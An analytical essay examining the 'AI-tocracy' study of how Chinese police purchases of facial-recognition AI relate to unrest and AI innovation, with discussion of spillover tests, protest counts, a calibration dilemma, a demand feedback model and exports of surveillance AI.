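Beraja and colleagues test whether contract winners gained at their rivals' expense by looking at firms that never won a government contract. They find no significant harm to these firms after eight quarters in any of three tests.

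Firms based in prefectures that experienced unrest produced 24 more products, including 9.8 commercial ones. This is more than twice the gain from winning a contract, which is too large to be a believable spillover. Something else about those places or periods was probably helping AI firms, and the weather-based estimates are meant to address this kind of problem.

A more informative test is whether output changed at uncontracted firms based in the same prefecture as the winner of a politically motivated contract. It barely did (0.003 products, with a standard error of 0.071). But the margin of error allows a loss of about 0.14 products per firm, which in a city with 80 such firms would cancel the winner's gain of 10.7. Large losses for individual rivals are therefore unlikely, but the test cannot establish that the industry as a whole produced more.

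In the last test, firms that shared a parent company with a contract winner made 1.4 more commercial products, while their total output fell by a statistically insignificant 0.5. Since the total also includes government and general-purpose software, these figures imply that general-purpose output fell by about 1.8 products. The firms may have shifted towards commercial work, or described their products differently, without becoming more inventive.

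*AI-tocracy* acknowledges that its three tests do not cover every possible spillover. Its data also cover only facial-recognition firms, so they cannot show whether the contracts drew talent and money away from other kinds of AI or from other industries. In Laursen's *China's AI-Tocracy Quells Protests and Boosts AI Innovation*, an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Yuchtman warned that an economy focused on tools of repression may neglect other technologies it needs. But better facial recognition might also improve the machine vision in self-driving cars. Yuchtman called the extent of such spillovers between fields of AI "an interesting open question for the engineers".

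## How the finding is used in arguments about entrenched autocracy

The computer scientist Oren Etzioni cites "AI-tocracy" in a 2026 essay for the technology news site GeekWire on whether AI helps or harms democracy. He starts with an argument from Yuval Noah Harari's book *Nexus* that centralising power used to be expensive for dictatorships because total surveillance required armies of informers. Etzioni writes that AI "removes the cost". As evidence, he points to a "feedback loop" in China, in which unrest leads the government to buy facial-recognition AI, which then suppresses later unrest.

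"AI-tocracy" does not measure the cost of surveillance. The closest it comes is finding that police departments hired fewer officers after buying AI, but they also bought more cameras after unrest. In *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (2025), Valentin Weber writes that the present system is "corrupt, costly, and takes a lot of human effort to run". Etzioni's loop also leaves out innovation, the part that makes the relationship self-reinforcing in the paper. Without innovation, unrest leads to purchases that reduce unrest, and the process tends to settle down.

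Other writers make larger claims about AI and lasting power. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, quotes the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's warning about "infinitely stable dictatorships". In *Extreme power concentration*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours expects AI-enabled power concentration to reinforce itself, since rulers could use their AI advantage to secure their regimes. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho explores an unlikely but catastrophic scenario in which elites no longer need other people's labour and so lose their reason to keep democratic institutions. 80,000 Hours and Carvalho are mainly concerned with future AI that could replace soldiers and most workers. "AI-tocracy" is relevant to their arguments because it measures a case of a government using AI for political control, though that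 AI is far more limited.

"AI-tocracy" claims less than the arguments that use its finding. In a footnote, Beraja and colleagues write that they do not take their findings to mean that China's stability is "primarily achieved through AI technology (yet)", or that its AI innovation comes mainly from repression. They describe AI as one component of the state's coercive capacity and treat the self-sustaining outcome only as a possibility. The abstract, however, states without qualification that "AI innovation entrenches the regime".

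Anyone who uses the paper's estimates to argue that autocracy will become permanently entrenched has to assume that fewer local protests help the regime survive, that the cycle keeps itself going, that newer AI works in the same way, and that other countries can copy China.

### Local protests and the survival of the regime

Most protests that observers record in China are about money, housing or land. A regime can tolerate thousands of disputes over wages and management fees each year, and may even learn from them which local officials are causing trouble. Weber argues that the leadership now hopes to get this information directly from cameras and sensors, without local officials distorting it. But this could backfire, because people have less reason to excuse a central government that can see everything. Security agencies have long allowed complaints about local officials because such complaints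 direct anger away from Beijing.

Large protests that spread between cities are more dangerous to the regime than small, local ones. On 13 October 2022, banners on a Beijing bridge called for elections and the removal of Xi Jinping, China's leader. On 24 November, ten people died in a high-rise fire in Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang, and many people blamed the city's covid lockdown. Thousands of people then protested in several cities, holding up blank sheets of paper. The biggest of these White Paper protests took place in Shanghai, more than 3,000 kilometres from the fire. According to Weber, the White Paper protests were probably the largest anti-government demonstrations since 1989.

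On 7 December the government announced a sweeping relaxation of its covid rules. It survived the crisis partly by giving protesters much of what they wanted.

The White Paper protests do not contradict the estimates in "AI-tocracy". The paper's data end in 2020 and exclude national events, and in its main estimate, one standard deviation more AI reduces the effect of weather conducive to protest by only about a quarter. But the protests show why that estimate is weak evidence about regime survival, because a technology could prevent many small protests and still fail in the rare month when people across the country share a grievance.

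Sudden protests without established organisers may be especially hard to prevent, because a list of known activists is little help against a crowd that forms within hours. Since 2024, the American non-profit Freedom House has counted at least 30 large protests that began with harm to a person or an animal. In August 2025, police in Jiangyou, Sichuan, broke up a protest over the bullying of a teenage girl, and thousands of people gathered the same evening, some chanting "give us back democracy". Facial recognition can help police find the participants in such protests afterwards.

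### The calibration dilemma

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that prediction has a built-in weakness as a tool of repression. A system that scores people by risk needs a threshold above which it flags someone. A low threshold catches more real opponents but also flags more innocent people, who may turn against the government, while a high threshold misses real opponents. They call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

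Suppose a city of 1,000,000 people has 100 protest organisers, and a system catches 99% of organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 99 organisers and 9,999 other people, so fewer than one in a hundred of the people it flags are organisers. If the police raise the threshold until the system catches only 80% of organisers but wrongly flags just 0.1% of others, it flags 80 organisers and about 1,000 others, and misses 20. The people wrongly flagged still far outnumber the organisers because organisers are so rare.

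Anastasopoulos and Lian expect governments to swing between the two errors, tightening control at sensitive moments and loosening it after a backlash. They call this "threshold whiplash", and their main example is the sudden end of the covid lockdowns. That example shows a government reversing a repressive policy under pressure, but it is weak evidence that AI in particular produces such swings, because the lockdowns were a public-health policy rather than the output of a system for predicting dissent.

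Better technology can also make the dilemma less severe. If the system in the first example wrongly flagged only 0.01% of people, it would flag about 100 innocent people instead of 9,999. Anastasopoulos and Lian reply that the problem will not disappear, because real threats are rare, citizens adapt to surveillance, and officials manipulate the numbers their superiors judge them by. That is plausible, but the consequences of a mistake also matter. A false alarm that leads to a second automated check creates less anger than one that leads to an arrest.

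The dilemma is a stronger objection to claims that AI will identify future rebels than to the finding in "AI-tocracy" that facial recognition suppresses unrest. Matching a face to an identity does not require predicting that person's politics, and surveillance can deter people without identifying who is likely to rebel. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that digital surveillance can discourage speech and help regimes find opponents, at least in the short run.

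### Rising protest

Recorded protests in China rose after the period that "AI-tocracy" covers. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2025* counted 5,343 events in 2025, up 44% from 3,704 in 2024. In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, an article for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) cite the Monitor's rising counts as a reason to doubt that surveillance has given the government the control it wanted. They add that surveillance may still be suppressing some dissent.

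The counts then fell. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor* (2026) recorded 846 events from April to June 2026, 45% fewer than a year earlier. In 吳 (2026), *中國「異見」遍地開花！美NGO統計*, the Taiwanese news site Newtalk reported the latest count of 948 events from July to September, which was 33% lower than a year earlier but higher than in the previous quarter. Workers led 44% of these 948 events and homeowners led 27%. The total since June 2022 is 16,845 events.

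Freedom House attributes much of the fall to censorship. The Monitor uses a machine-learning algorithm to help collect events from news reports, civil society groups and Chinese social media, and gives priority to collective action in public places. In February 2026 China's internet regulator told platforms to remove or hide content that "incites negative feelings". By Freedom House's preliminary estimate, protest posts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, fell by half from March to June, compared with the year before the campaign. Even before the campaign, two-thirds of a sample of 2,970 Douyin posts about protests had disappeared. The recent decline is therefore poor evidence that surveillance works. The earlier rise is better evidence that protest increased, because censorship would normally hide events. However, changes in what people post or what the Monitor can find may also have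 contributed to the rise.

A rise in protest is compatible with "AI-tocracy", which estimates unrest relative to what would otherwise have occurred. Suppose surveillance always prevents a quarter of protests, and an economic slump raises the number that would occur without surveillance from 4,000 to 8,000 a year. Actual protests would double from 3,000 to 6,000, even though surveillance would prevent 2,000 instead of 1,000. Freedom House does link the growth in wage protests to a slowing economy.

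This reply holds for the suppression estimate, but not for the larger claim about entrenchment. A regime has to deal with the protests that actually happen. If a slump can increase unrest faster than surveillance reduces it, the regime's security still depends heavily on the economy.

Carrozza and colleagues also suggest that surveillance may create discontent by weakening trust in public institutions. The method in "AI-tocracy" could miss part of this effect. If surveillance in some places reduced trust across the whole country, the quarter fixed effects would absorb the change, so the comparison between prefectures would not show it.

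### Whether the loop sustains itself

Beraja and colleagues estimated the two halves of the AI-tocracy cycle separately. They did not test whether the additional software suppressed more unrest than older software had. The AI stock counts contracts, so it gives an early system the same weight as a much better one from several years later.

There is also a puzzle about demand. If unrest leads police to buy AI, and the AI reduces unrest, successful purchases should reduce later purchases. A simple model makes this clearer:

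Unrest = s − a·K

Next quarter's AI stock = (1 − d)·K + b·Unrest

Here *s* is the number of unrest events that would occur each quarter without AI, and *K* is the current AI stock. Each unit of stock prevents *a* events, the police sign *b* contracts per event, and a share *d* of the stock becomes useless each quarter.

With invented values of s = 10, a = 0.1 and b = 0.5, the stock approaches 100 if the systems last forever (d = 0). Unrest approaches zero and the police stop buying, which leaves the regime secure but AI firms without a customer. If 5% of the stock becomes useless each quarter, the stock settles at 50. Each quarter then has 5 events, and the police sign 2.5 contracts to replace old systems.

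In this model, the need for renewal therefore keeps demand steady but does not make it grow. Innovation can raise or lower demand. If better software prevents three times as many events per unit of stock, purchases fall from 2.5 to 1.25 contracts a quarter. If it also makes old systems obsolete three times as fast, purchases return to 2.5. Protesters who learn to evade existing systems would also increase demand, by making those systems obsolete sooner.

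There is some evidence of renewal. Weber reports that Chinese cities bought systems from different firms that often could not exchange data, and that integrating the systems has been a priority for fifteen years. In March 2025 the computer maker Lenovo introduced an upgrade to the "City Brain" platforms that many cities use, in which AI agents can carry out decisions as well as suggest them.

Police may also buy AI because they fear unrest. Their demand would then depend on s, the underlying threat, and would not fall when surveillance succeeded. Purchases in "AI-tocracy" were already slightly above normal before unrest, which fits this explanation. A report by the research group Tibet Watch, as summarised in Human Rights in China's *HRIC Weekly Brief* (2026), also fits. Using police tenders and procurement records, it found that the authorities had deployed drones across Tibet for "stability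 maintenance", especially in areas prone to protest.

Recent unrest appears to account for only a small part of police demand for facial recognition, based on the estimates in "AI-tocracy". At one additional contract for every 27 events, the unrest in an average prefecture would produce about 0.09 contracts a quarter, or 5% of the 1.7 it signs. The paper's larger, weather-based estimate raises this to about 10%. This rough calculation ignores purchases in later quarters and any lasting difference between places with more and less unrest. But it implies that a fall in unrest would barely reduce demand.

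That solves the puzzle, but it also makes the feedback loop weaker, since something other than local unrest must be driving most purchases. One possible cause is national surveillance campaigns, which may have political motives that would not show up in a comparison between prefectures. In their later study of trade, Beraja and colleagues also cite subsidies, tax incentives and programmes to recruit AI talent as causes of the industry's strength.

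### From facial recognition to newer AI

Chinese police now use AI that can do more than match faces. Weber writes that language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek can let officers search hundreds of thousands of cameras for a person in a green hoodie, for example. In March 2025, a police bureau in Hangzhou introduced a humanoid robot to work alongside drones, four-legged robots and driverless cars. Weber expects that AI agents will eventually cancel dissidents' travel bookings and that robots will make arrests. For now, police describe the machines as "digital assistants, not digital deciders", and the robots are not allowed to arrest anyone.

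These systems could do work that the older technology left to people. Weber quotes the political scientist Minxin Pei, who argues that millions of informers, "more than cameras or artificial intelligence", have allowed Beijing to suppress dissent. A camera can record who entered an internet café, but until now a person has had to visit and intimidate the customers. If AI takes over that work too, estimates from 2014 to 2020 may greatly understate how much it can help a ruler, and they would be a poor guide to the size of the effect because no prefecture in the data had anything similar.

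The innovation half of the argument may apply less well to language models. Police video is useful for training facial-recognition software, but language models learn mainly from text, which firms can get with less help from the police. DeepSeek developed general-purpose models that police could then adopt, so the technology moved from the commercial market to the state. Governments may not need a domestic supplier either. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) describes Anthropic's disclosure that a suspected intelligence operation aligned with the Chinese government had misused its Claude models. As general-purpose AI becomes more useful for surveillance, a regime has less need to sponsor its own innovation to benefit from it.

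### Selling surveillance abroad

"AI-tocracy" ends with the worry that "autocrat-supporting AI may beget more autocracies". Beraja and colleagues followed this up in their 2025 trade study, which used the same kinds of sources for exporters worldwide and found 1,636 surveillance-AI deals between 2008 and 2021. Their main analysis covers the 100 largest economies, with 1,488 deals. China had 238 deals with 83 countries, and the United States had 211 with 57.

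A big exporter sells more of everything, so the study compares surveillance AI with other advanced goods, such as robotic and genomic products. For exporter i, importer j and technology s, it estimates:

Tradeᵢⱼₛ = β₀ + β₁·Chinaᵢ + β₂·AIₛ + β₃·(Chinaᵢ × AIₛ) + controls

Trade equals 1 if the two countries trade in that technology and 0 otherwise. β₃ measures how much more China's exports lean towards AI than other countries' exports do. The estimate is 0.474, or 47.4 percentage points.

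A separate regression covers only China's exports. Compared with its exports of other frontier technologies, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. Adjusting for Chinese aid barely changed this figure. The figure for the United States was close to zero.

The sizes of these estimates are hard to reconcile. The first regression implies that China is about 12 points more likely to export AI to a given country than to export another frontier technology. The second implies that it is 38 points less likely to do so for autocracies and weak democracies, and 60 points less likely for mature democracies. The simple counts are easier to interpret. Autocracies and weak democracies averaged 2.2 deals with China and 0.8 with the United States, while mature democracies averaged 1.6 and 2.4. Mature democracies also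 bought about twice as much surveillance AI overall.

Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy facial recognition AI from China in years of unrest, with no sign of a rise beforehand. Mature democracies did not do this, and purchases of other frontier technologies did not follow the same pattern. These results support the claim that governments buy surveillance AI in response to unrest, but the study does not estimate whether the systems reduced unrest after they arrived. The imports also coincided with a decline in the quality of elections, but the technology may not have caused it, since governments that turn to surveillance may also be restricting elections in other ways.

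A government that imports facial recognition may gain political control, but much of the money goes to a foreign firm, and any benefit to innovation may also go abroad. Russia is a better candidate for the full cycle of AI-tocracy because, as Beraja and colleagues note, it uses facial recognition for political control and has leading producers of its own.

Other research suggests that surveillance AI can support repression without an autocratic government. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They found features that enable authoritarian practices, including weak regulation, ineffective human oversight and police use of administrative data, in both democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations. They had expected these features to differ greatly between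 regimes. The study cannot show how common the features are, or whether they weaken democracy as a whole, because it covers only six cases, chosen partly for their public documentation.

Carrozza and colleagues think that AI may most help governments that lack China's existing apparatus, and that it adds relatively little to an established autocracy. China spent decades building its system on a network of neighbourhood committees, local officials and police stations. Other governments can now buy important parts of the technology ready-made, which gives aspiring autocracies a shortcut. Once a government connects the technology to a national identity database, a later government may find it hard to remove.

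Governments that import Chinese facial recognition software do not also get China's neighbourhood committees. If the cameras work in China largely because officials can follow up on what they record, a government without those officials may get much less from the same equipment. But if AI can replace the officials, importing governments could control unrest without building a similar local network. To test this, researchers would need to measure unrest in importing countries before and after the systems began operating, and compare places with strong and weak local policing.
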